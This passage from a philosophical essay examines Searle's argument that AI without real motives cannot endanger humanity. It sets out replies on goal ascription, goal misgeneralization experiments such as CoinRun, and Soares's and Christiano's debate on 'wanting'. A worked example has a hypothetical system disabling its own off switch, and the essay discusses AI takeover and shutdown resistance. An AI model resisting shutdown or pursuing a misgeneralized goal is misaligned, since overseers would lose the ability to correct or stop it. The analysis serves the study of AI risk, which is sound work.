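The language model picked up useless keys equally often whether we say it wanted them or was easily distracted. Many people who worry about AI would make a similar point about catastrophe, since the people a machine kills are dead whether or not it wanted to kill them. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that machines far more intelligent than humans could come to control the future. John Searle, however, concluded in his 2014 review of the book that machines without real motives can't pose this danger.

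Searle's review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, appeared in the October 9, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. It also covers *The 4th Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi's book on information technology. Searle starts from his earlier view that people assign computation to machines.

### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, Searle's argument runs as follows:

1. When a machine computes, its changes of electrical state are observer-independent, but the computation is observer-relative, because it depends on someone who could interpret those changes.
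2. Motives are real only in a conscious being, and running a program does not make a machine conscious.
3. So computers have no real motives.
4. A machine that sets out on its own to destroy us must have a real motive for doing so.
5. So no computer can set out on its own to destroy us.
6. So we are in no real danger of superintelligent computers killing us all by themselves.

Searle supports step 1 with the history of the word "computer", which once meant a person who did calculations and was later applied to machines. He argues that when a person adds 2 and 2, the adding is real regardless of who is watching, but that when a pocket calculator does the same sum, there is "no psychological reality at all" in it. A blogger who quotes this passage in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) thinks it is a quibble about words. The blogger imagines a machine that argues with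 us about whether it is intelligent, and asks why anyone would then care what we call it.

For step 2, Searle uses his Chinese room thought experiment, in which he sits in a room and follows a program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. His answers make the people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his narrow conclusion is that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but can't produce real understanding. Preston explains how step 1 leads Searle to the same conclusion. On Searle's view, what a mental state is about is an observer-independent fact, while computation is observer-relative, so a machine can't acquire such states merely by computing.

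This is less than Searle needs for step 3. Even if a program can't give a machine motives, the machine might have them because of what it is made of, as Searle thinks people do. He accepts this in principle. An artificial heart pumps blood, unlike a computer model of a heart, and an artificial brain would likewise have to produce consciousness. Searle says nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry it would need. So his claim that computers have no motives depends partly on a judgment about their hardware, not only on the observer-relativity of computation.

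Most of Searle's critics grant step 3 for the sake of argument, and we do the same in the rest of this section. If the argument fails even with step 3 granted, we can know that it fails without settling what consciousness is.

### Searle on why behavior is not enough

Searle anticipates the reply that only behavior matters, and he agrees that for many purposes appropriate behavior is enough. Nobody cares whether a computer that flies planes, drives cars or wins at chess is conscious. But he thinks the fear of superintelligence is different because it is a fear of malice. If we are worried about a machine with malicious motives, he writes, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and he thinks it can't be real without consciousness.

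Searle's objection answers only people who fear malice itself. A pedestrian who is afraid of driverless cars is afraid of being hit by one, and Searle agrees that a car can drive without being conscious. He also finds it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognize. By his own account, then, machines with no motives could kill everyone. He denies only that they could do it because of their own beliefs and desires.

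The argument therefore supports step 5 at most. To get from there to step 6, Searle would need to show that a machine without motives kills people only when some person wants it to. Machines that malfunction are a counterexample. Rob Bensinger's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a malfunction at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Defective code made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million before tax. Nobody at the firm wanted the loss, and on Searle's view the software didn't want anything.

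Some readers have nevertheless accepted step 6. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Peter Levine writes that computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against us, because they won't want to. He makes an exception for people misusing computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactors. He also says that if we change a computer's instructions to keep ourselves in charge, it will have no objection. A computer without feelings wouldn't mind the change, but we can't infer from its lack of feelings that it wouldn't act to prevent it. Tables are safe because they stay where we put them, and a forest fire is dangerous even though it has no desires either.

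In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) objects to another passage, where Searle writes that if a system's inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard thinks this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behavior. He points out that Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe. Searle's passage is more reasonable in context, since he is discussing how to build an artificial brain. Someone trying to create consciousness has failed if the result only behaves as though it were conscious, but its behavior would still affect the people around it.

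The comparison with hearts also counts against Searle here. A computer model of a heart can't pump blood, but a computer that controls a real pump can. Similarly, a program that controls machinery can do real damage even if it only simulates thinking.

### Replies from Bostrom, Russell, Bensinger and Häggström

Bostrom had already addressed this point in the book. He defines superintelligence in a way that leaves open whether it is conscious, and in a footnote he declines to assume that a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts and desires that are really about something. He believes that it could, which contradicts step 3, but he says that the matter "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". If he is right that it is irrelevant, step 6 would not follow even if step 3 were true. Bensinger notes that Searle never mentions these passages. But showing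 that real motives are irrelevant would require an explanation of how the harm would come about without them, which the footnote does not give.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers such an explanation in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He was answering other skeptics rather than Searle, but his point counts against step 4 if "sets out to destroy us" covers anything that would kill us. Russell says that when a system optimizes a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad for them.

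For example, suppose that a system divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river. If x is the farm's share and y is the river's, then x + y = 100. The system's objective is the size of the harvest, which grows with x and doesn't include y. The best solution is x = 100 and y = 0, so the river runs dry and the fish die, though nothing in the system is hostile to fish. The qualifier "often" is needed because, if the crops could use only 80 units and the system could leave the rest unused, any value of y from 0 to 20 would be equally good for the harvest. Variables outside the objective go to extremes when pushing them there frees up something that increases the objective.

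Russell's reply does not require malice or consciousness, but it does require an objective, because it begins with a system that is optimizing something. If engineers trained the system instead of writing the objective into it, one observer might say that it maximizes the harvest, and another that it minimizes the flow of the river. Since x + y = 100, both descriptions fit everything the system does, and the river is dry in either case.

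Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that the danger comes from the objectives people give machines. He writes that a very competent machine is dangerous if the people who specify its objectives can't say completely and correctly what they want, even if the machine never becomes conscious and comes up with objectives of its own. Searle treats the same fact, that people supply a machine's purposes, as a reason not to fear the machine.

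Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) uses a thought experiment to isolate the role of consciousness. Someone gives you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You analyze the code and find that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program carries out a plan that defeats its opponent. You then learn that the code also creates a form of consciousness. Russell asks whether this would change anything. He clearly expects the answer to be no, since he has just written that "no behavior has consciousness as a prerequisite".

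That last claim is stronger than he needs. Bensinger is more cautious and allows that a machine might have to be conscious to plan as well as people do. If so, machines that are not conscious would be safer because they would be less capable. This would be a much better argument for step 6 than the one Searle gives, but he can't easily use it, because he has conceded that a program running on silicon might in principle duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain. Olle Häggström notes this concession in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog.

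Häggström builds his reply on that concession. Borrowing from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody, he puts "z" (for "zombie") in front of mental words. A z-desire is whatever structure produces the outward signs of a desire in a computer duplicate of a brain. People can form new desires, including a desire to wipe out humanity, so a duplicate could form the corresponding z-desires. Häggström thinks Searle must either accept this or take back his concession.

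Häggström's other example is an ordinary chess program. It scores each position with a formula, and adjusts the numbers in that formula by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may come to give high scores to certain positions with both its rooks on the same column, and it will then tend to move them there, although no programmer told it to. On Searle's view the program has only a z-desire to move the rooks, but that doesn't make the program easier to beat. Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine that z-wants paperclips couldn't arrive at a z-desire to remove the people in its way.

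This reply is directed at the phrase "all by themselves" in step 6. Chess programs show that a machine without real desires can develop tendencies nobody gave it. This doesn't establish that a more capable machine would develop a tendency to kill people, and Häggström asks only why it couldn't.

Bensinger also uses chess, because Searle had denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played the game. Searle thought Kasparov could play only because he was conscious of playing and of things like a threat to his queen. Bensinger imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue may crush them. This person will care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at bringing them about, but not whether it meets some definition of a chess player. Bensinger doesn't dispute steps 1 to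 5 with this example, only that step 6 follows from them. He says we can call the outcomes a system tends to produce its "goals" if we like, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the word.

He is right about the danger to the person on the board, who only needs to predict where the knight will go. It is less clear whether he is right about Bostrom's argument as a whole. "The outcomes that Deep Blue tends to produce" is easy to apply because chess has fixed rules and a definite way to win. Applying the phrase to a system acting in the wider world raises the same difficulties as Carlsmith's goal-free version of the argument.

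In *What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does* (2014), a software engineer agrees with Searle that machines have no desires but argues that companies, governments and charities can supply them with aims. Once an organization has translated its objectives into instructions, adaptable machines could carry them out without a human operator, and they might replace the organization's staff one job at a time. On this view, step 3 is true but step 4 may not matter, because the motive behind a disaster would not have to belong to the machine or to any single person.

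### The probability of harm

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the main point these replies share in a passage that a commenter quotes in *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion started by a user called Forumite. Chalmers proposes to measure intelligence entirely by behavior and dispositions to behave. He observes that if machines produce outputs that seem superintelligent, they will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent.

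We can make this exact. Once we fix a system's policy and its environment, the probability of a harmful outcome contains no term for the goal that anyone ascribes to the system:

P(harm | π, E, G) = P(harm | π, E) = Σ over h in H of [ Π over t of π(aₜ | past) × E(oₜ | past, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, G is any goal ascription, and E is the environment, meaning the probability of each response to each thing the system might do. H is the set of all courses of events that count as harmful. Within one course of events h, aₜ is the system's action at step t, oₜ is the response, and "past" is everything that happened up to then. We multiply the probabilities of all the actions and responses in a course of events to get its probability, then add up the results for every course of events in H. G appears on the left but isn't used in the calculation.

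The formula also holds if goals are real features that cause behavior, so goal realists and goal reductionists can both accept it. A real goal would affect what happens by making the system act in certain ways, and π already includes those actions. Similarly, a gambler who knows how often a loaded die lands on six can work out the odds of a bet without knowing how the die was loaded.

Suppose a system has a 0.2 chance of disabling its off switch each day, and each disabling has a 0.5 chance of causing harm. Engineers restore the switch every night, and we treat the days as independent. The chance of harm on any one day is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the chance of a day without harm is 0.9. The chance of ten days in a row without harm is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of harm within ten days is about 65%.

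One observer says that the system wants to survive. Another says that it wants to finish its task, which it can't do once someone has turned it off. A third agrees with Searle that it wants nothing and that its circuits merely pass from one state to another. All three should expect harm with a probability of 65%. To get a different figure, we have to change the policy, the environment or the standard of harm:

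| Change to the example | Chance of harm per day | Chance of harm within ten days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 65% |
| Say that the system wants its task done instead of survival | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 65% |
| Say that the system wants nothing | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 65% |
| Retrain the system so that it disables the switch half as often | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 40% |
| Add a backup so that only one disabling in ten causes harm | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 18% |
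| Adopt a stricter standard that counts only a tenth of the original incidents as harm | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 10% |

The chance of harm stays the same even if we move the system's boundary, as long as both descriptions cover the same events. Suppose that the harm occurs when a motor overheats while the switch isn't working. If we count the motor as part of the environment, the policy contributes the 0.2 and the environment contributes the 0.5. If we count the motor as part of the system, the policy is different, and the full chance of 0.1 a day comes from the system's own behavior.

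It matters that the environment stays fixed, because it includes people, who react to descriptions. In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an essay for The Hedgehog Review, Ned O'Gorman is not reassured by Searle's review, partly because he thinks that we already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires, and that this is a greater danger than truly intelligent machines. In the example, engineers who thought the system wanted to survive might install a second switch in another building, while engineers who thought it wanted nothing might stop checking the first one. Either belief, even if false, would change the chance of harm by changing what the engineers did.

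Holding the policy fixed is also different from holding fixed what has happened so far. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, uses a version of the reply to argue that AI is a distraction. He imagines swarms of cheap 3-D printed drones that kill people at random. He thinks it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists, an AI system or a random process is sending them, so we should worry about controlling the drones and not about the algorithm.

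The victims of the first attacks would be dead whichever sender was responsible. But suppose the police then find a way to jam the drones. The random process would carry on as before, the teenagers might give up, and a capable AI system might switch to another frequency. The four senders could have the same record for a week and still have different policies, which would lead to different numbers of deaths later. Lanier is right that the source of the attacks doesn't matter if the policies are the same, but we would want to know whether the algorithm's policy is the same as the others.

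### Whether harm is also observer-relative

People obviously choose one part of the formula, the set H. Someone might object that if goals are suspect because they depend on an observer, harm is suspect for the same reason.

Searle's own work contains most of an answer. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* reproduces passages from his book *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) in which he distinguishes two meanings of "objective". A judgment is objective if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or point of view, such as the judgment that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632. A thing is objective if it exists whether or not anyone experiences it, as a mountain does. Pain is subjective as a thing, because it exists only when someone feels it. But "I now have a pain in my lower back" can still be an objective judgment, because a fact makes it true.

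Harms fall in different places on this scheme. Death is a biological event and doesn't depend on anybody's attitude. Pain depends on the person who feels it, but not on whether an observer describes that person as being in pain. So on Searle's view, the victim's suffering is real even if the machine's malice is not. Financial loss is observer-relative, because money exists only as long as people treat it as money, but it is still a fact that Knight Capital lost $440 million. The same would be true of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise.

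In his reply to the review in The New York Review of Books, Floridi points out that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism eating it, yet sand is never food. He was defending his account of information, but much of what we call harm works the same way. A dose of a drug that cures an adult might kill a child, so whether the dose is harmful depends on who takes it, but not on what anyone decides about it.

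Other cases do depend on values. People disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe if humans handed power to machines that ran the world well, and no measurement would settle the question. Here the probability of harm is relative to a standard, much as the passenger's velocity is relative to the train or the track. Everyone who adopts the same standard will get the same answer, as in the last row of the table. Humans, who are the ones asking whether they are in danger, also set the standard. This doesn't weaken the reply, because the standard stays the same when we compare different goal ascriptions.

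A defender of Searle could ask why people may choose a standard of harm but not a frame for ascribing goals. They may choose both, but a standard of harm only has to pick out which outcomes to count, which it can do without predicting anything. In the argument from power-seeking, a goal ascription is supposed to predict outcomes. Two people can therefore apply different standards of harm to the same expected future, but if they ascribe different goals to a system, they may expect different futures.

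The reply works only if H is restricted to harms that we can describe without mentioning motives, such as deaths, blackouts, or people no longer being able to turn a system off. Some words for harm already include a motive. A killing is murder only if the killer meant to do it, and a rebellion requires rebels with some aim. If H contained only murders, the ascribed motive would decide which deaths to count, and Searle could truthfully say that a machine without motives never murders anyone. His phrase "rising up" and Levine's word "overlords" also suggest a motive.

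### Possible harm and likely harm

The reply shows that a machine without real goals can cause harm, but not that one is likely to. In the example, the figure of 65% follows from the figures of 0.2 and 0.5, which the reply does not justify. If the system never disables its switch, the same formula gives a probability of zero, again under every description. The Knight Capital case adds little evidence that such harm is likely. It shows that software can cause a large loss that nobody wanted, but a 45-minute fault is very different from the permanent loss of human control.

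Some of the critics do claim that harm is likely, but their arguments rely on objectives. Russell writes in *If We Succeed* that the way people now build AI makes the loss of control "almost inevitable", because such systems pursue fixed objectives that people have specified badly. Bensinger expects a sufficiently advanced planning system to converge on treating humans as resources or competition just by continuing to output the actions that its planning algorithm favors. This is a form of instrumental convergence, and it requires a system that ranks outcomes and plans to reach the ones it ranks highly. Neither claim requires consciousness, so Searle's objection doesn't apply to either, but both go beyond the statement that harm is the same under any description.

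Nobody knows a future system's policy in advance, so goal ascriptions can still affect estimates of risk. Suppose an engineer can't tell which of two policies a new system has. Under the first, it disables its switch with probability 0.2 a day, as before. Under the second, it never does. If the engineer gives each policy a 50% chance, the overall chance of harm within ten days is half of 65%, or about 33%. Now suppose the engineer took the first policy seriously mainly because the system seemed to want to survive. After reading Searle, the engineer decides that the system wants nothing and lowers the chance of the first policy to 10%. The overall chance of harm falls to about 7%.

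The formula doesn't rule out this change of mind, because it applies only once we have fixed the policy. But Searle's argument is a bad reason for the engineer to change their mind. If the engineer's evidence was that the system had resisted shutdown in tests, that evidence is just as strong after we rename the desire a z-desire. The engineer would have a better reason if the test results fitted several goals equally well, and those goals implied different behavior in the situations the system will face next.

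## Whether an ascribed goal can support a forecast

Arguments about AI risk are forecasts of what AI systems will do once they are more capable than any system so far and have opportunities that no system has had. One way to make such a forecast is to work out what goal a system has been pursuing and expect it to pursue the same goal in new situations. This may not work, because two goals may fit everything the system has done and still call for different actions next. The reply to Searle doesn't help with this problem, because someone who ascribes one goal may expect harm while someone who ascribes the other does not.

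### The coin and the right-hand wall

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to demonstrate *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Its only input was the screen's pixels, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

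Everything the trained agent did on the training levels fitted two goals, touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. Rewarding the agent the first time it did either would have given the same reward on those levels, so any policy that did well by one goal did equally well by the other. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

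*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 new levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that ignored the screen and only ran or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Anything that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the agent's success rate may not show that it wants the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

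Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so "run to the right" may not be a perfect description either. They also tested a third candidate goal, heading for the wall. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more variation helped further. This is encouraging, but they knew which feature to vary because they had created the ambiguity themselves.

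CoinRun doesn't show that the agent's goal was observer-relative. After training, the agent was disposed to run past a misplaced coin, whether or not anyone ever misplaced one. The two goals predicted the same behavior only in the levels that people had looked at, and moving the coin distinguished them. No such test could distinguish the two goals of the thermostat with a candle next to its sensor, since both observers agreed about everything it would do. A forecaster can use either goal for the thermostat, but choosing the wrong one in a case like CoinRun can produce a wrong forecast.

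The experiment is still a problem for anyone who treats a goal ascription as a summary of past behavior. Before the coin moved, "the agent goes for the coin" and "the agent goes to the right" were equally good summaries. Neither gave a reason to expect the agent to do one or the other once the coin was somewhere else.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent seems to have learned to pursue a means for its own sake. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

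### The same ambiguity in larger models

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, looked for the same failure in other systems, including language models. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression with two unknowns by first asking the user for their values. Gopher then asked for the missing values when an expression had one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often asked what 6 was. The ten examples were consistent with both "ask for any missing values" and "ask at least one question before answering".

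Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more reward, although it could observe its losses. An agent that did nothing would usually have done better. They therefore distinguish goal misgeneralization from simply breaking down, and think it can be much more harmful. Their definition requires only that the system could have pursued the intended goal and that its behavior fits some other goal. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or have any desire, so a goal reductionist can accept the definition.

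*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines a technique meant to give a language model more guidance about which goal to learn, by training it on documents about its intended values before fine-tuning it on tasks. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (pieces of text) about a "Charter". They then fine-tuned it on examples where following the Charter and maximizing profit always led to the same action, and tested it where the two called for different actions. If the technique worked as hoped, the model would follow the Charter in these tests. In experiments with models from 10 to 100 billion parameters, the researchers found that the benefits were not robust and that models did not always generalize as expected.

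These results show that the problem doesn't disappear in larger models, but not how common it is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general proof that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals may produce a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere, though the proof doesn't show that this is likely. Unexpected behavior can also be broader than pursuing the wrong one of two goals. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to cases where fine-tuning on one narrow kind of data, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave across many subjects.

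### The charge of equivocation

Several critics think that AI risk arguments equivocate by using "goal" in two senses. In the thin sense, a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps us predict what the system does. In the thicker sense, a goal is a drive that persists in all circumstances and leads the system to protect itself and gather resources. The critics say that the evidence supports only goals in the thin sense, while the arguments' conclusions require drives.

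Jan Broersen of Utrecht University made this charge in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a response to a paper by Stephen Omohundro. As Broersen reads the paper, even a chess program could be dangerous in the right circumstances, because extra computing power would help it win and people might be in its way. Broersen doubts that chess programs have goals, but accepts for the sake of argument that it is useful to talk as if they did. He mainly argues that such a goal has meaning only within the program's search space, the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search. Stealing a computer is not a chess move, so no amount of computing power would lead a chess program to consider it.

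Broersen expects the reply that someone could build a program whose search space includes actions in the outside world. He thinks this begs the question. If we taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, he writes, we shouldn't be surprised if it killed its opponent. But he agrees that we could expect a program with such a wide search space to find the tactics that Omohundro describes. This is a large concession, because a language model that can write and run commands on a computer has a far wider search space than a chess program. Broersen's argument therefore works for chess programs but doesn't cover the systems that people now worry about most.

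Lance Fortnow makes a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Computers Don't Want*. He says that in an early chapter of their book they argue only that we can reason about AI as though it had desires, but that in later chapters they treat it as having preferences and acting in its own interest. He thinks this "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He argues that a computer follows simple instructions, and that any behavior that looks goal-oriented results from its training and is not evidence of independent agency.

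Fortnow may be right about the mechanism, but we can't use his description to predict what a system will do. The CoinRun agent also followed its instructions, and its behavior also resulted from its training. Someone who knew both facts still couldn't have predicted that it would keep running to the right when the coin moved.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry draws the distinction most explicitly in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), where he writes that we use one word for two very different things. Evolved creatures have drives that stay the same across contexts and come with a deep impulse toward self-preservation, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no sense of self. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings deceive predators doesn't consciously intend to deceive them, but its genes do better if the trick works. He thinks a deployed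 language model shows only the appearance of deception, because nothing about its future copies depends on whether it deceives anyone.

Boudry also discusses a reply from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about advanced AI. The group defends talk of motives by saying that engineers at AI companies use it too, because it is "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that this assumes there is no other way to make sense of the systems' behavior. He is right that the usefulness of such talk doesn't show that a system has a drive. But forecasters want useful predictions, so the dispute should be about the range of situations in which these predictions hold.

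Boudry's claim that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them is too strong, because nobody programmed the CoinRun agent to run past coins. His contrast between evolved and digital goals is better read as the claim that an AI system's dispositions will change or disappear when the context changes. We can test that claim without deciding what counts as a goal.

The charge of equivocation therefore succeeds against arguments based only on how well a goal predicts a system's behavior in familiar situations. A high score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure would show that the goal predicts behavior well in those situations, but it wouldn't follow that the system will resist being turned off. Bostrom and Carlsmith instead derive self-preservation from planning. This doesn't require an evolved instinct, but the system must consider what would happen if it were turned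 off and act on its conclusion.

### Tending toward an outcome without taking every chance

A system can also tend toward an outcome without looking for every way to promote it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the term *pseudo-agent* for a machine that pushes toward a goal but isn't a utility maximizer. A utility maximizer always does whatever it expects to score highest on some utility function. If that function is wrong, the maximizer could easily be dangerous, because almost any resource might raise its score a little.

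She says that all of us are pseudo-agents at best, because exact maximization takes too much computation for any physical system. Pseudo-agents lie on something like a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows. Much further along is a system that would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

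Grace is most interested in *weak pseudo-agents*, which make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough rules, it might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy it or try to make its own behavior more consistent.

In a house where every door is open, this robot and one that plans might tidy equally well, and "its goal is a tidy house" would predict the behavior of both. If someone locks the kitchen, the planning robot may look for the key, while the rule-following robot will do whatever its rules specify for locked doors. The ascribed goal fits both robots' past behavior but supports a forecast only for the planning one.

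Grace doubts that economic pressure leads all the way to maximizers. Customers want systems that can work out on their own how to do a job, but not drastic side effects, and employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She imagines an economy full of AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. These systems make forecasts and strategic plans, but they don't manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the behavior pattern their designers gave them.

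She presents this as a gap in the argument, not a prediction. In 2022, she guessed that machine learning mostly produced something like the rule-following robot, but added that the concern was about future systems. Companies have since built agents that pursue tasks over much longer periods, so her example is now a worse model of the most advanced systems. Her main question remains open, because a system can plan for hours within a job and still not take every opportunity outside it. Nobody has measured how much goal-directedness would lead to disaster, or how strongly training and markets push toward that amount.

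### Wanting in the behaviorist sense

Nate Soares replied directly to this kind of doubt in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He uses "want" "in the behaviorist sense", to mean reliably reaching an outcome despite obstacles, much as he and Yudkowsky later did in their book. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might begin to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

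Soares then argues that systems able to do long, difficult tasks will want things in this sense, and considers this almost a tautology. Large engineering projects run into unforeseen problems. A system that switched to a new target at each problem would not finish, so one that finishes has probably kept returning to the same target.

He also claims that a system's target may differ from the one people trained it to reach. Humans evolved to want food and friends, which went along with having many descendants until humans invented birth control. By the time people notice that an AI system has the wrong target, he writes, they will have built something excellent at getting around obstacles, including people who try to shut it down.

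Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in their book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their example of the chess program Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of openings, and they conclude that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". Kraus thinks their comparison with evolution is shaky, because evolution had no overseer who could pause it, check its progress and introduce clever test cases. Engineers can do all of these things. Langosco and colleagues, for example, introduced a test case when they moved the coins.

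The behaviorist definition partly answers the charge of equivocation. If a system has overcome a thousand different obstacles to reach the same outcome, we have some reason to expect it to overcome the next one. This is ordinary induction and doesn't depend on a second meaning of "want". But the inference weakens as the new obstacle becomes less like the old ones. A person asking the system to stop differs in important ways from a missing file or a broken tool, especially if training has rewarded the system for stopping when asked.

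A reader of Soares's essay raised a version of this problem using a chess program, which does nothing if you overturn the board, swap the pieces or refuse to make its moves for it. If the program counts as wanting to win, wanting in this sense doesn't help us predict what it will do in the real world. If it doesn't count, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

Another reader replied that the program wants to win only within the boundaries of chess, because its training could not teach it about anything else. A model trained on all the text and images people could collect, and able to output anything, would have much wider boundaries. If developers then trained it very hard never to lose at chess, it might find ways to succeed outside the game. Others pointed out that the easiest way never to lose is not to play. So even people who agreed on the training target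 disagreed about what the system would do.

The exchange suggests that a behaviorist goal ascription should state the range of conditions it covers. Without that range, "it wants to win," said of a strong chess program, could mean that the program reaches checkmate against any legal replies, which is true and predicts its next game very well, or that it reaches checkmate whatever happens, which is false.

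### Christiano's reply to Soares

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said that Soares's definition of wanting does not capture the sense that arguments about AI risk require. A language model may give good advice when we describe a situation and ask how to reach some outcome despite the obstacles. If we then connect its answers to machinery that carries them out, the whole system will keep returning to its target after every setback. By Soares's definition, this system wants the outcome, and Christiano accepted that one could define the word this way. But the model itself would be only a tool that answers questions, even though the task was long.

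Other participants considered what the missing part might be. In the language model agents of the time, people wrote the prompts and the surrounding program that kept the model on task. They could also read its intermediate goals in its written reasoning. One participant compared such a model to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting them toward a distant aim. This arrangement could achieve long-term results without a hidden or unintended objective.

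A defender of Soares answered that this would be very safe but would still count as wanting, since the wants in the essay's title need not be hidden or uncontrollable. The defender proposed agreeing first that long tasks require wanting, then arguing about whether people can see and choose what a system wants. Christiano's side replied that nobody disputed the first point, and that the important question was whether the part of the system people didn't understand would keep pursuing its own target in new situations.

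The two sides agreed that readable reasoning would make such agents much safer, and that this advantage might be lost if agents got most of their ability from reinforcement learning instead of prompts and human-written programs. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard stage in training the most advanced models. The example of the redirected employee is therefore a weaker guide to today's agents, though we can't infer from this what targets they have acquired.

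In a later review of the essay, Steven Byrnes accepted its main insight but denied that it showed humanity was doomed. He noted that people who worry that AI will pursue long-term goals and investors who complain that it doesn't yet do so are talking about the same ability. But a system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aims. Or it might want things in a way that doesn't make betrayal look good in new situations. People could also choose not to build systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves. The first two possibilities are consistent with Soares's definition, so the definition leaves open the cases that matter most for risk.

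There is also some evidence about how models fail on long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if its answer changes with each attempt. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, incoherence rose the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models became more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

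This finding is evidence against assuming that a system that fails at a long task was consistently pursuing a wrong goal. It is weaker evidence against Soares's claim, which is about tasks that succeed. Suppose a system reaches its target in 95 of 100 attempts and fails in a different way in each of the other five. Its errors are highly incoherent, but it still wants the target in the behaviorist sense. The study also measures errors against answers the researchers supplied as correct, and newer models have surpassed the ones it tested.

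### Whether behavior is enough

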